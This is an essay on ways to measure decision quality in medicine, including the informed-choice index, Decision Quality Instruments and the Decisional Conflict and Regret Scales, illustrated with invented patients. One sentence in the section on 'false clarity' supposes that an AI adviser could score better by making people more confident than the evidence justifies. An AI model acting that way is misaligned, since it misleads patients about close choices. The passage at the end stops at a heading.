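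The knowledge test also favoured the decision aid. It tested whether people knew that, among 1,000 people over ten years, screening prevents only a few deaths and gives a few hundred people a false alarm. The aid presented such figures in diagrams. The standard booklet described the benefit only as a reduction of up to one third in the risk of dying from bowel cancer, so its readers had little chance of answering correctly. This is a fair criticism of the booklet if people need the absolute numbers to decide well, but otherwise the trial partly measured how well people remembered the aid.

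Paul Hewitson pressed this point in The BMJ's *All rapid responses*, the journal's page of online comments on the trial. He wrote that the two groups understood equally well that a test can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and that they differed only on the numerical questions. Even the people with the decision aid averaged just 3 of the 8 marks on those questions. Smith and colleagues replied that approximate answers earned marks and that they had never expected expert precision.

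### Where to draw the line

Hewitson also objected to how attitudes were divided into "positive" and "negative". Nearly everyone liked the test, and he put the dividing line at 27.3 out of 30 for the standard booklet and 26.4 for the decision aid. Someone given the standard booklet who chose the most favourable answer to three of the six questions and the next most favourable to the other three would score 27 and be classed as "negative". Smith and colleagues replied that they had used one median for the whole sample, which moves the line slightly but leaves it near the top of the scale. They accepted that "positive" and "less positive" might be better labels.

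Splitting attitude scores at the median can label people as negative towards a test they like. Even if everybody likes the test, about half will score below the median, and they can count as informed only by refusing it. A decision aid could then raise the index by discouraging people who were mildly in favour from taking the test.

The trial's figures suggest a possible problem with splitting attitudes into positive and negative. Hewitson notes that 72 percent of the control group lacked adequate knowledge, so 28 percent had it. Since 12 percent made an informed choice, only about 43 percent of those with adequate knowledge acted in line with their attitude. Chance would give 57.5 percent, if their attitudes and uptake were like those of the whole control group. This calculation is rough because it concerns only about 50 people, but knowledgeable people seem unlikely to have acted against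 their own views more often than chance would predict. More probably, many of them liked the test enough to take it but scored just below the cutoff for a positive attitude.

Other researchers have used different cutoffs between positive and negative attitudes. The protocol *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening* sets a fixed threshold of 24 on a scale from 6 to 30, so a woman who scores 23 is classed as having a negative attitude even though her answers are well above neutral. The Dutch study *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* uses a scale from 4 to 20 and counts scores above 14 as positive and scores below 10 as negative. Leaving a gap between the two is more sensible, but researchers then have to decide what to do with people who score from 10 to 14.

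One option is to exclude people with a neutral attitude. *Offering non‐invasive prenatal testing as part of routine clinical service* examined the choices of 218 women offered a blood test that screens for fetal conditions. The researchers excluded the 12 women with a neutral attitude and those who had chosen an invasive test instead. Of the remaining 197 women, 149 (75.6 percent) made an informed choice. Including the 11 neutral women who had not chosen an invasive test, and counting their choices as inconsistent, would have lowered the figure to about 72 percent. The difference is small here, but excluding neutral people would matter more for a decision that leaves many people undecided, which is where a decision aid should be most useful.

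Pass marks for knowledge are no easier to justify. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening*, a trial of screening for inherited blood disorders, required more than 5 correct answers out of 10. The researchers called this a pragmatic decision and acknowledged that one could argue for requiring all ten. The index is now also used for treatment decisions. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, the protocol for a trial in multiple sclerosis, defines adequate knowledge as the score that the top 30 percent of patients reach at the start, so the standard depends on how much the other patients know.

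Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, show how much the pass mark for knowledge matters. In a survey of women invited to their first mammogram, the researchers varied the required score between 8 and 13 correct answers out of 13. The share of women counted as having made an informed choice ranged from 19 to 88 percent, although their knowledge and behaviour were the same throughout. Marteau and colleagues had written in 2001 that calling knowledge "good" or "poor" implies an absolute standard, which they hoped somebody would develop. Ghanouni and colleagues found little progress after 15 years and doubt that such a standard is realistic.

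They question the choice of facts to test as well as the pass mark, because someone must decide which facts matter. Breast screening can lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Some people consider this the main harm of screening, while others would rather not tell women about it for fear of alarming them. A knowledge test that gives one mark for overdiagnosis and one for false alarms treats them as equally important. Experts also disagree about how often overdiagnosis happens, so even the answer marked correct can be disputed.

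### Consistency that comes too easily or fails for the wrong reason

The attitude questions measure how a person feels about having the test, which is very close to whether she intends to have it. In *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions*, a study of 407 people, attitude and intention had a strong correlation of 0.64. But attitude accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in intention, so a match between the two is far from guaranteed.

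When nearly everyone likes a test and takes it, chance alone produces most of the matches between values and choices, so a decision aid has almost no room to add more. Wong, Asim and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, reviewed eight trials, only one of which checked whether women's choices fitted their values. In that trial, choices were consistent with values for 94.2 percent of women who had used a decision aid and 92.7 percent of those who had not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

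When consistency is already high, the index changes almost entirely because knowledge does. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people act in line with their attitude, whatever they know. If a leaflet raises the share with good knowledge from 30 to 60 percent, the index rises from 24 to 48 percent, even though everyone makes the same choice as before. Supporters can reply that this is still an improvement, because a person who takes a test for good reasons has decided better than one who takes it in ignorance. But the knowledge score alone would have shown that people learned something, and the rise in the index doesn't show that the leaflet also helped anyone act on their values.

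Attitude also has the weakness of a stated preference, because researchers take it as given. Testing Ruth's knowledge rules out some poor reasons for liking surgery, but it does not show whether she has weighed pain relief against risk and recovery.

Behaviour depends on more than values. If Ruth knows the facts, wants to do the bowel test and then loses the kit, the index counts her choice as uninformed. Bekker mentions disposable gloves as one way to make the test easier. Adding a pair to every kit could increase the share of choices counted as informed by helping people who already wanted the test to complete it, without improving their knowledge. The opposite error can also occur, because a person with good knowledge and a lukewarm attitude who forgets about the kit can count as an informed refuser.

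Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring intentions instead of actions, so that lost kits and missed appointments don't affect the result. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*, a Spanish trial that closely followed the methods of a 2015 Australian trial by Hersch and others, defined an informed choice as adequate knowledge and an intention that matched the woman's attitude. But an intention is even more similar to an attitude than an action is, and many people who intend to have a test never have it.

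### Decision Quality Instruments

Sepucha and her colleagues instead developed Decision Quality Instruments, questionnaires that each cover a single decision. They include the breast surgery questionnaire and one on knee osteoarthritis. By 2013 the team had field-tested instruments for 14 decisions. The short versions contain five questions on knowledge, five on goals and four on how clinicians involved the patient.

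The knowledge score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and "I am not sure" counts as wrong. The developers chose the questions by listing facts from the clinical evidence and asking patients and clinicians to rate how accurate and important each one was. What people need to know is still a matter of judgment, but people who have faced the decision and people who treat the disease share in making it.

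Patients also rate how important different goals are to them, and the researchers compare these ratings with the treatment each patient received. Besides the stated preference and the regression model from the breast surgery study, Sepucha and colleagues describe a dissonance score, which is the average importance a patient gave to the goals that count against the treatment she had. Ruth gave surgical risk an 8 and a short recovery a 7, so if she has surgery her dissonance is 7.5 out of 10. That is high, but the score leaves out the 9 she gave to pain relief, her main reason for having the operation.

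The two approaches can therefore give different results for Ruth. If she answers four of the five knowledge questions correctly, likes the idea of surgery and has it, she has made an informed choice by the Marteau index. On a Decision Quality Instrument, she would get 80 percent for knowledge, but her dissonance score would indicate a poor fit between her goals and her operation. We can't tell from the scores alone whether her overall liking for surgery reflects something important that the list of goals omits or is a first impression that she would revise if she thought about the recovery.

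Sepucha and colleagues define a good decision by knowledge and concordance together, but they report the two scores separately. This avoids having to choose a pass mark for knowledge and shows which half of the definition an aid improved. But separate averages do not show how many patients were both informed and well matched, since the best-informed patients could be the ones whose treatment fits worst. Counting those patients would require a pass mark, which brings back the problem of cut-offs. Sprosen and colleagues report that only 4 percent of the work in the 2010 review of concordance, and 20 percent in its 2015 update, assessed whether patients had made an informed decision overall.

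### Should researchers keep the single index?

The best evidence for keeping this measure of informed choice comes from the reply to Hewitson. Smith and colleagues reanalysed their trial with a fixed threshold for a positive attitude, and the decision aid still led to more informed choices (39 percent, compared with 16 percent without it). When they replaced attitude with a measure of how clear people felt about their values, the figures were 35 and 14 percent. Raising the pass mark for knowledge to 9 out of 12 left a gap of about 20 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original analysis.

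The reanalysis answers much of the objection about cut-offs, at least for comparisons within a trial. The share of people who count as informed may depend heavily on the pass mark, as it did in the mammogram survey, while the difference between two groups stays much the same. It is therefore much safer to conclude from the trial that the decision aid increased the number of people who make informed choices, given the facts the researchers chose to test, than that a third of people with an aid make them. The reanalysis does not meet the objection that the test favoured the aid, because every version used the same questions.

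Supporters have also compared the index with interviews. In *Development of a measure of informed choice*, women whom interviewers judged to have good knowledge averaged 6.8 on a simplified questionnaire, against 3.2 for those judged to have poor knowledge. Attitude scores also differed in the expected direction, and the simplified and standard questionnaires gave similar rates of informed choice (54 and 51 percent). The questionnaires therefore pick up differences that interviewers also find. The protocol for the multiple sclerosis trial also defends the index on the grounds that patients who meet its criteria more often realise their preferences. This is weaker evidence, because acting in line with one's attitude is already part of the index.

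Some researchers have tried to repair the index by adding a fourth requirement, that the person has deliberated. In the study of prenatal blood tests, 95 percent of the women in the final analysis reported deliberating, so the requirement excluded few of them. It would matter more where people accept a test out of habit.

Ghanouni and colleagues recommend replacing the single figure with the answers to each knowledge question, continuous scores for knowledge and attitude, and a regression analysis of how strongly each is associated with uptake. They illustrate the advantage with an imagined leaflet on overdiagnosis. Women who read it learn about overdiagnosis and feel less positive about screening, but just as many attend. Separate results would show all of this, while the index might show only a fall in informed choices, because more women now attend despite a "negative" attitude.

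*Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish trial, reported knowledge, attitude and uptake as separate outcomes rather than as an overall index, because any cut-off would be arbitrary. Separate outcomes take more work to analyse, and testing several at once makes a chance finding more likely. Ghanouni and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks but consider them easier to deal with than a cut-off that nobody can justify.

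## Judging a decision by how clear and certain the person feels

Neither a knowledge test nor an attitude score would detect that Ruth is stuck. She may know the risks of surgery, lean towards having it, and still put off the surgeon's appointment three times because she keeps changing her mind. Meanwhile her knee hurts and she has started neither treatment. On the view that people decide well when they feel clear about their decision, an aid should prevent this kind of failure.

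In *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019) trace the idea of decisional conflict to the psychologists Janis and Mann, who used the term for a person's wish both to accept and to decline the same option. It became a recognised nursing diagnosis in North America in 1988, and Annette O'Connor later developed a questionnaire based on it. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, people in decisional conflict waver, want to delay, question what is important to them and cannot stop thinking about the decision, and some sleep badly or feel their hearts race.

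The case for measuring this uncertainty depends on its causes. In the *User Manual* for the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), O'Connor (1993) accepts that some of it comes from the decision itself, because the stakes are high or every option means giving something up. But people are also more uncertain when they feel uninformed, unclear about their values, unsupported or under pressure, and an aid can help with all of these. If Ruth wavers because nobody has told her how long recovery takes, a page on recovery may settle the matter. Supporters of the scale need not claim that certainty makes a choice correct, because avoidable distress is bad in itself and Ruth is the best judge of whether she feels it.

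*Appraisal of primary outcome measures used in trials of patient decision support* (2008) assessed the main measures used in 35 trials against eight criteria, including reliability and ease of use. The DCS was one of only two measures that met at least six. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019) found 394 articles that had reported DCS data by March 2015. Most of the studies used the scale to evaluate decision support.

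### Sixteen statements

The person first ticks the option she prefers, or "unsure". This answer does not count towards the score. She then rates how much she agrees with 16 statements, grouped into five subscales.

| Subscale | Statements | What the person agrees or disagrees that she has |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | Knowledge of the options, of their benefits, and of their risks |
| Values clarity | 3 | A clear idea of which benefits matter most, which risks matter most, and which of the two matters more |
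| Support | 3 | Enough support, enough advice, and freedom from pressure |
| Uncertainty | 3 | A clear best choice, a feeling of being sure, and an easy decision |
| Effective decision | 4 | An informed choice that reflects what is important to her, satisfies her and is likely to last |

"Strongly agree" scores 0, "agree" 1, "neither agree nor disagree" 2, "disagree" 3 and "strongly disagree" 4. The total is:

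DCS = (sum of the 16 answers ÷ 16) × 25

A score of 0 means no conflict and 100 means extreme conflict. Each subscale is scored the same way, using its own number of statements instead of 16. Some papers report averages from 1 to 5, which readers can convert to the 0 to 100 scale by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25.

Suppose Ruth has studied both treatments, discussed them with her surgeon and worked out what she wants. The better pain relief from surgery and the burden of recovering from it matter almost equally to her. She strongly agrees with 13 of the statements and disagrees with the three about certainty. Her answers add up to 9, so her total score is 9 ÷ 16 × 25, or 14.1, while her uncertainty score is 9 ÷ 3 × 25, or 75.

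Frank, another invented patient, believes that knee replacements never fail or cause infections. He strongly agrees with all 16 statements, including the one about knowing the risks, and scores 0. The manual labels the ends of the effective decision subscale "good decision" and "bad decision", and Frank's answers put him at the good end.

Shorter versions give more weight to uncertainty. As Pozzar and colleagues note, researchers give the four effective decision statements only to people who have already decided. Everyone else answers the other 12, and Ruth's answers to those give a total of 18.8. A ten-question version for people with limited reading skills offers only "yes", "unsure" and "no", scored 0, 2 and 4. If Ruth answers "no" to its two questions about certainty and "yes" to the rest, she scores 20.

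The shortest version, the SURE test, has four yes-or-no questions for use in clinics. They ask whether the patient feels sure of the best choice, knows the benefits and risks, is clear about which of them matter most, and has enough support and advice. A single "no" counts as decisional conflict. Ruth would fail because of her one doubt, even though her total on the full scale is low.

### What counts as a high score

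According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about carrying them out. Someone who answers "agree" to every statement scores 25, and 37.5 is halfway between agreeing and having no opinion. The manual cites no study for either cut-off. In *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions* (2019), the second part of the 20-year review, Garvelink, Boland and colleagues also found that scores below 25 were associated with implementing decisions. But that association does not show that anything in particular changes at 25.

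Many patients score between the two cut-offs, a range the manual doesn't interpret. In the studies that Garvelink and colleagues reviewed, people facing treatment decisions had an average score of 32.5 at the outset. *Suboptimal quality of female oncofertility care*, a study of women who had faced decisions about preserving their fertility, goes further than O'Connor did and treats any score below the lower cut-off of 25 as the absence of decisional conflict. Under that rule, Ruth has no decisional conflict, even though she scored 75 for uncertainty.

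O'Connor's original study, *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), tested the questionnaire on 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. Some of them completed it again two weeks later, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. Internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different statements go together, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. These are good figures for a questionnaire, but they show only that it measures something consistently.

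The study also found that the scale distinguished people with firm intentions from people with uncertain ones, as expected of a questionnaire that asks whether they feel sure. More usefully, it distinguished people who had accepted or refused the vaccine from people who were putting off the decision. Its correlation with knowledge was only −0.16, so differences in conflict accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in knowledge scores. Patients like Frank are therefore a problem for anyone who takes a low score as a sign that people know the facts.

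Deciding whether to have a flu vaccine is also much less demanding than choosing a cancer treatment, and the 1995 paper called for tests on more difficult decisions.

### How the scale can reward false clarity

The main objection to using the DCS to measure whether aids work is that an aid can score worse for truthfully showing people that their options are almost equally good (near-equipoise). In *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*, Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018) argue that the three uncertainty statements have this effect, and that an aid will do better on the scale if it makes one option look like the obvious winner. They call this bias "false clarity".

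Suppose researchers test two aids for Ruth's decision. Both explain the treatments equally well, but one shows her that the choice is close for someone with her values, while the other ends with a page that makes surgery seem clearly best. She scores 14.1 with the accurate aid and could score 0 with the misleading one. That difference is almost twice the average benefit in a Cochrane review that Kaltoft and colleagues cite, where scores across 42 trials were 7.22 points lower with a decision aid than with usual care. Any adviser, including an AI, would also score better on this measure if it made people more confident than the evidence justified.

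Kaltoft and colleagues examined 20 trials from the review that reported all five subscales. Uncertainty was the worst of the five scores in 18 of the 20 groups that used an aid and in 12 of the 20 that received usual care. On average, the uncertainty score was 46 percent higher than the mean of the other four with an aid, and 22 percent higher with usual care. Aids therefore seem to do more to make people feel informed, clear and supported than to make them feel certain.

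In five of the trials, people who used the aid were more uncertain than people who did not, but in three of those five they also felt better informed. Kaltoft and colleagues suggest that these aids may have improved decisions by increasing uncertainty. That is possible, but a confusing aid could produce the same pattern, because people can feel better informed without understanding more. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know how close the options really were for each patient, and the reanalysis lacks this information.

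The effect on a trial's overall result is also smaller than it might seem from the objection, because uncertainty accounts for only 3 of the 16 statements. If an aid lowers the other four subscales by 10 points each and leaves uncertainty unchanged, the total still falls by 8.1 points. If uncertainty instead rises by 10 points, the total falls by 6.3. Uncertainty would have to rise by 43 points to cancel the benefit. A useful aid is therefore unlikely to look worse than no aid. The distortion is more serious when researchers compare two aids that inform people equally well, because certainty may then be the main difference between them.

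The problem is even worse with the SURE test, where certainty makes up a quarter of the score. O'Connor reports answers from 1,474 patients whom clinics had referred to video decision aids. Among the 204 with prostate cancer, 96 percent said they knew the benefits and risks of each option, but only 59 percent felt sure about the best choice. The figures for 89 women facing surgery for early breast cancer were 96 and 60 percent. Both decisions are preference-sensitive, yet the test counts everyone who still feels unsure as being in conflict.

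### Whether conflict should fall at all

Kaltoft and colleagues object mainly to one subscale, but other critics reject the goal of reducing decisional conflict. Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, call this goal "conceptually untenable" and propose dropping it. They argue that the measure rests on the assumption that conflict is bad for decisions, when careful thought about the possible outcomes and one's own goals may increase it. If Ruth had always supposed that a worn knee means an operation, she might have felt no conflict until she learned about exercise therapy from an aid. Her score could then rise as she began to think about the decision properly.

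Vickers (2017), in *Decisional conflict, regret and the burden of rational decision-making*, opens with a moral dilemma. Someone in a jungle comes upon soldiers about to execute some villagers, and the officer offers a deal that involves killing. Few people would judge the decision to be better because the person found it easy. Vickers treats conflict as part of the burden of deciding rationally, so low conflict can mean that someone has stopped reasoning, as with a patient who may feel very calm after leaving everything to the surgeon.

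The theory behind the Decisional Conflict Scale only partly supports the idea that less conflict is better. According to Pozzar and colleagues, Janis and Mann held that people make mistakes because they want to escape the stress of a difficult decision quickly. A patient who decides on surgery the evening after her diagnosis may have ended her conflict by rushing to escape that stress.

Uncertainty is also a reasonable response to the facts of some decisions. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* describes a study in which people making decisions for intensive care patients scored higher for uncertainty than on any other subscale. Someone who must guess what an unconscious relative would want has good reason to be unsure, and more information about the options would not remove that doubt.

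These arguments show that a lower score is not always better, but they do not show that all conflict is useful. Ruth gains nothing by wavering over a recovery time she has misunderstood. The disagreement is about how much of the conflict in a group comes from avoidable causes like this and how much comes from a hard choice, and the total score does not separate the two.

Misra-Hebert and Kattan defended the goal in a letter about Vickers's editorial, and Kaltoft and colleagues quote that letter. In it, Misra-Hebert and Kattan accept that rational decisions can involve conflict, but think the conflict should be temporary and give way to certainty, through either careful thought or a clear recommendation from a doctor. Vickers, in *Response re: Letter to Editor* (2017), took their main point to be that conflict is a problematic endpoint only in the short term. Kaltoft and colleagues object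 that the letter wrongly denies that two options can remain equally good for someone after she has considered everything.

Both sides may be right about different statements on the scale. Ruth could choose surgery, expect to stick with her decision and be satisfied with it, while still denying that it was easy or that surgery was clearly best. She may never become sure which treatment is better, even after she has committed to one. If researchers wait until she has had time to commit, they can reasonably hope for a low score on the effective decision statements, but not necessarily on the uncertainty statements.

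The evidence on timing is a problem for Misra-Hebert and Kattan's position. Garvelink and colleagues found that decisional conflict scores were highest before people decided and fell afterwards. Decision aids lowered them in the short term, but after more than six months the scores had stayed the same or risen. The measured benefit therefore appears early, when even people who defend lowering conflict as a goal accept that some conflict is healthy, and it has not clearly lasted. The evidence is rough because the review summarised many different studies rather than following one group of people over time.

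Most studies do not report when in the decision process they measured decisional conflict. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* concludes that this makes their scores difficult to interpret. If patients in one trial complete the scale before they see the surgeon, and patients in another complete it after they have booked the operation, a ten-point gap between the trials may be due to the timing rather than the aids.

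### Separate scores and unmet needs

Supporters of the scale can answer much of the criticism by reporting the subscales separately. Sepucha and colleagues, in their 2012 chapter for the IPDAS Collaboration, suggest the informed and values clarity subscales as possible measures of the decision process. Scores on these two do not get worse when an honest aid leaves someone unsure. Ruth's scores, 75 for uncertainty and 0 for everything else, suggest a close decision or a cautious temperament. If her 75 had been on the informed subscale and the rest 0, the obvious response would be to give her more information. Her total would be 14.1 in both cases, so the total alone does not show the difference. Frank would still score 0 on every subscale, so evaluators also need a knowledge test.

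Separate scores are useful only if each subscale is reliable by itself. Pozzar and colleagues analysed the answers of 473 men with localised prostate cancer who had not begun treatment. Internal consistency was at least 0.85 for the informed, values clarity and uncertainty subscales, but only 0.57 for support. In a second trial, which used the ten-question version, the figure for support was 0.34. Two of the three support statements did little to distinguish men with high conflict from men with low conflict. Average scores in the first trial were 52.3 for uncertainty, 38.2 for feeling uninformed, 34.9 for unclear values and 29.8 for lack of support, so a single total would have combined different problems.

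Kaltoft and colleagues would interpret the weak support subscale differently. They distinguish a reflective measure, whose items are all signs of one underlying state, from a formative measure, whose items together make up the thing measured. Fever and chills may both be signs of one infection, so they should tend to occur together. Pain and poor mobility both reduce quality of life, but a person can have one without the other. Similarly, Ruth could have plenty of advice and still be under pressure from her daughter. If decision quality is formative, a low correlation between the items on advice and pressure would not be a fault in the questionnaire, and high internal consistency would not be evidence in its favour.

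The DCS gives every statement the same weight. MyDecisionQuality, an instrument that Kaltoft, Dowie and others developed, instead weights the components of a good decision by how much each matters to the person deciding. This respects differences between people, but it makes aids harder to evaluate. A man who attaches no importance to being informed could rate his decision highly while knowing almost nothing, and an aid that taught him the facts would not raise his score. Kaltoft and colleagues accept that decision quality, as they define it, does not exist apart from the instrument that measures it, so it is hard to see what could show that the instrument was wrong.

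A more modest defence is that the DCS measures what people need, while other instruments measure the quality of the choice. The Ottawa framework lists decisional conflict among the needs that decision support should address, and assigns only the uncertainty subscale to it. It lists lack of knowledge, unclear values and lack of support as separate needs, and the quality of the decision as an outcome. A nurse can use the questionnaire to decide what to discuss with a patient. If Ruth says that she doesn't know the risks, the nurse can explain them. If she is unsure only because the options are close, the nurse can tell her that her uncertainty is reasonable.

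The framework is only partly consistent with this defence, because it also counts a reduction in needs as a better decision process. A fall in uncertainty therefore still counts as a success, whatever caused it. The 2020 version also lists hasty decisions and premature closure (settling on an option too early) among the things that can impede good deliberation. The DCS is poorly suited to finding people with these problems, since many of them will feel informed and sure.

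### When scores are already low

An aid cannot do much to reduce decisional conflict when few people feel it. In *Women's Experiences and Preferences for Service Delivery of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, only 22 women, or 3.8 percent, scored 37.5 or more on the decisional conflict scale when they were offered a blood test for fetal conditions. A trial with conventional statistical power would need about 1,200 women in each group to detect a drop by half in that share. In such a setting, a finding of "no effect on decisional conflict" may mean only that scores were already too low to fall much, which statisticians call a floor effect.

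The women who declined the test were more likely to be in conflict than the women who accepted it (20.0 percent compared with 3.5 percent). The figures imply that only about ten women declined, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. One plausible explanation is that accepting what a clinic offers feels easier than refusing it. If so, an aid that helped more women refuse a test they did not want could raise the average conflict score while improving the fit between values and choices.

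### Delay and regret

The case for lowering conflict depends largely on what happens to people who feel it. In the manual, O'Connor cites a 2005 master's thesis by Qiao Sun that pooled earlier studies. It found that with each extra unit on the DCS, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay and 5 times more likely to express regret. The manual does not define the unit. It can hardly be one point out of 100, because a two-point difference would then make people nearly 3,500 times more likely to change their minds. If it is one step on the older 1-to-5 scale, it equals 25 points, the distance from agreeing with every statement to having no opinion on any of them. The thesis was never published, so its figures deserve less weight than their size suggests.

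The link with delay in the 1995 study is correlational, and the cause could run in either direction. People may put off a vaccination because they feel torn, or feel unsure because they haven't thought about it yet. Delay can also be reasonable. If Ruth tries exercise for three months before deciding about surgery, she loses little and finds out how well it works for her, which she couldn't learn from a leaflet.

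Studies of regret have the same limitation. The strongest correlation between conflict and regret, 0.71, comes from *Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy*, a study of 112 Chinese patients who needed a new way to pass urine after their bladders were removed. Yet 61 percent of the patients reported what the researchers classed as moderate or severe regret, even though the average conflict score was only 20.3, below the lower cut-off. Patients with more conflict tended to have more regret, but a low average conflict score did not mean that regret was rare.

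Part of such a correlation may come from asking similar questions twice. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients* found more regret among cancer patients who had more conflict over the device that delivered their drugs. The researchers gave both questionnaires after doctors had put the device in. They warn that lingering conflict may overlap with regret, especially in the uncertainty and effective decision subscales. For example, a patient who is no longer satisfied with her decision will score higher on both.

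In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) studied 258 pairs of patients and doctors in Canadian clinics. They avoided the problem of simultaneous measurement by measuring regret two weeks after the consultation. Patients who had experienced decisional conflict in the consultation were more likely to have regrets. Conflict was measured before regret, but this does not show that it caused the regret. Both could arise because the options were nearly equal, which makes the choice harder and lets the rejected option keep more of its appeal. In that case, an aid that hid how close the options were would remove the conflict but not the reason for regret.

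To show that reducing conflict changes what people do later, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to an aid that lowers conflict, then check whether fewer of them delay or abandon their choice. Even then, the aid might have worked by teaching them the facts rather than by making them feel certain. The Ottawa institute says more research is needed on how decision aids affect whether people carry out their choices and keep to them.

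## Judging a decision by later regret

A year after her operation, Ruth knows what the recovery was like, how much pain is left and whether she can climb her own stairs. People who favour regret as a measure think this makes her a better judge of the decision than any researcher. If she underestimated how much she would hate weeks on crutches, the values she stated beforehand reflected the same mistake, and her choice would still have received a good concordance score. Researchers who measure regret also don't have to decide which attributes to list or how many facts a person has to know.

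Regret is also a harm in itself. Someone who wishes she had never agreed to an operation is worse off for it, whether or not the wish is reasonable. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* lists regret as an adverse outcome, and its pooled trials showed no difference in regret between people with and without an aid. Witteman and colleagues want future trials of values clarification methods to report regret alongside decisional conflict, the choices people make and how well those choices fit their values.

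### Five statements about a past choice

Most researchers measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut, O'Connor and others published in 2003. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy*, a study of patients who had weight-loss surgery to qualify for a kidney transplant, lists the scale's five statements and explains the scoring. Each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more for greater regret, and the score is the average of the five.

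Suppose that Ruth chose surgery after careful thought, knowing that a few patients in every hundred suffer a serious complication, and became one of them. Her new joint became infected, she needed a second operation, and the knee still hurts. She might answer like this:

| Statement | Ruth's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |
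| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Disagree | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly agree | 100 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree | 25 |

The points add up to 275, so her score is 55. The weight-loss study classes 0 as no regret, 1 to 25 as mild regret and anything higher as moderate to strong regret. A patient can therefore be classed as having mild regret even though she denies regretting her choice. She scores 25 if she answers "agree" rather than "strongly agree" to the three favourable statements and "disagree" rather than "strongly disagree" to the other two.

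People tend to answer the scale's five items consistently, and *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* gives its internal consistency as 0.81 to 0.92. But most people score close to zero. Among the Canadian primary care patients whom Becerra-Perez and colleagues studied, the average score was 11.7 and the median was 5. Forty-three percent scored 0, and 12 percent scored 30 or more. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 61 percent of 136 patients reported no regret.

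Regret scores can be much higher when a health problem persists. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports an average of 28.8 among 1,373 Canadians, half of whom scored above 25. The average was highest, at 41.2, for those whose hardest decision had been whether to stop a treatment. These people were thinking of a difficult decision about a condition they still had, so their scores are weak evidence of how most patients feel about most choices.

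Regret scores have the same floor effect as decisional conflict scores when nearly half of a group already scores 0. If scores vary as much as they did in the Canadian clinics, a trial with conventional statistical power needs about 400 people in each group to detect a three-point difference. Because most people's scores have little room to fall and a lot of room to rise, the scale detects an increase in regret far more easily than a decrease.

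### Regretting the result, the treatment or the way of deciding

Ruth could wish the infection had never happened and still think surgery was the right treatment for her, which is outcome regret without option regret. She could also be delighted with her knee but resent having had only ten minutes to decide, which is process regret. In *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional regret*, Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues developed separate scales for outcome, option and process regret and tested them with men choosing between surgery and radiotherapy.

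The option and outcome scales include all five statements from the Decision Regret Scale. In a factor analysis, which groups statements by how closely people's answers move together, four of the five grouped with option regret and the fifth, about harm, grouped with outcome regret. The men treated "right" and "wise" as judgments of the treatment, though the words could also describe how a person decided. The Decision Regret Scale therefore has no statement about process.

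Men in the trial distinguished the choice from its results. Six months after treatment, agreement with "I regret the side effects I experienced" averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, while agreement with "I regret the choice that was made" averaged 1.5. At twelve months, poor urinary function correlated at 0.46 with outcome regret but only 0.18 with option regret. These results support the Decision Regret Scale, because most of its statements measure option regret, which depends less on how treatment turned out.

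The statement about harm can still raise the score of someone who has no regret. Suppose Ruth blames only luck and does not regret her decision. She endorses it as strongly as possible on the other four statements, but truthfully and strongly agrees that the choice did her a lot of harm. Her score is 20, four times the median in the Canadian clinics.

The statement "I would go for the same choice" is also ambiguous, since Ruth may wonder whether to answer using only the odds she knew when she chose or to take into account the infection she now knows about. Patients who had vocal fold injections expressed the most regret on a similar statement, averaging about 15 points, compared with 8 on the statement about harm.

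Process regret is hard to measure. Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues asked about it two weeks after the decision and before treatment, because earlier research had found that patients with better results remembered the decision as easier. But only one of the seven statements in their scale mentions regret. The others cover topics like knowing the pros and cons or wanting more information, and the scale had a correlation of −0.97 with an existing measure of informed choice. It nearly duplicates a measure of whether people feel informed, and it cannot show whether anyone later wishes they had decided differently.

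Other researchers have asked people afterwards about how the decision was made. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* reproduces an adapted scale that lets relatives say they wish the patient had taken more time or picked another surgeon. Such complaints may be more common than regret about the treatment. In *Longitudinal regret and information satisfaction after deciding*, a trial of a prostate cancer decision aid in 18 Dutch hospitals, 15 percent of the men regretted their treatment choice after a year, but 36 percent were dissatisfied with the information they had received when deciding.

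### Luck, adaptation and wrong forecasts

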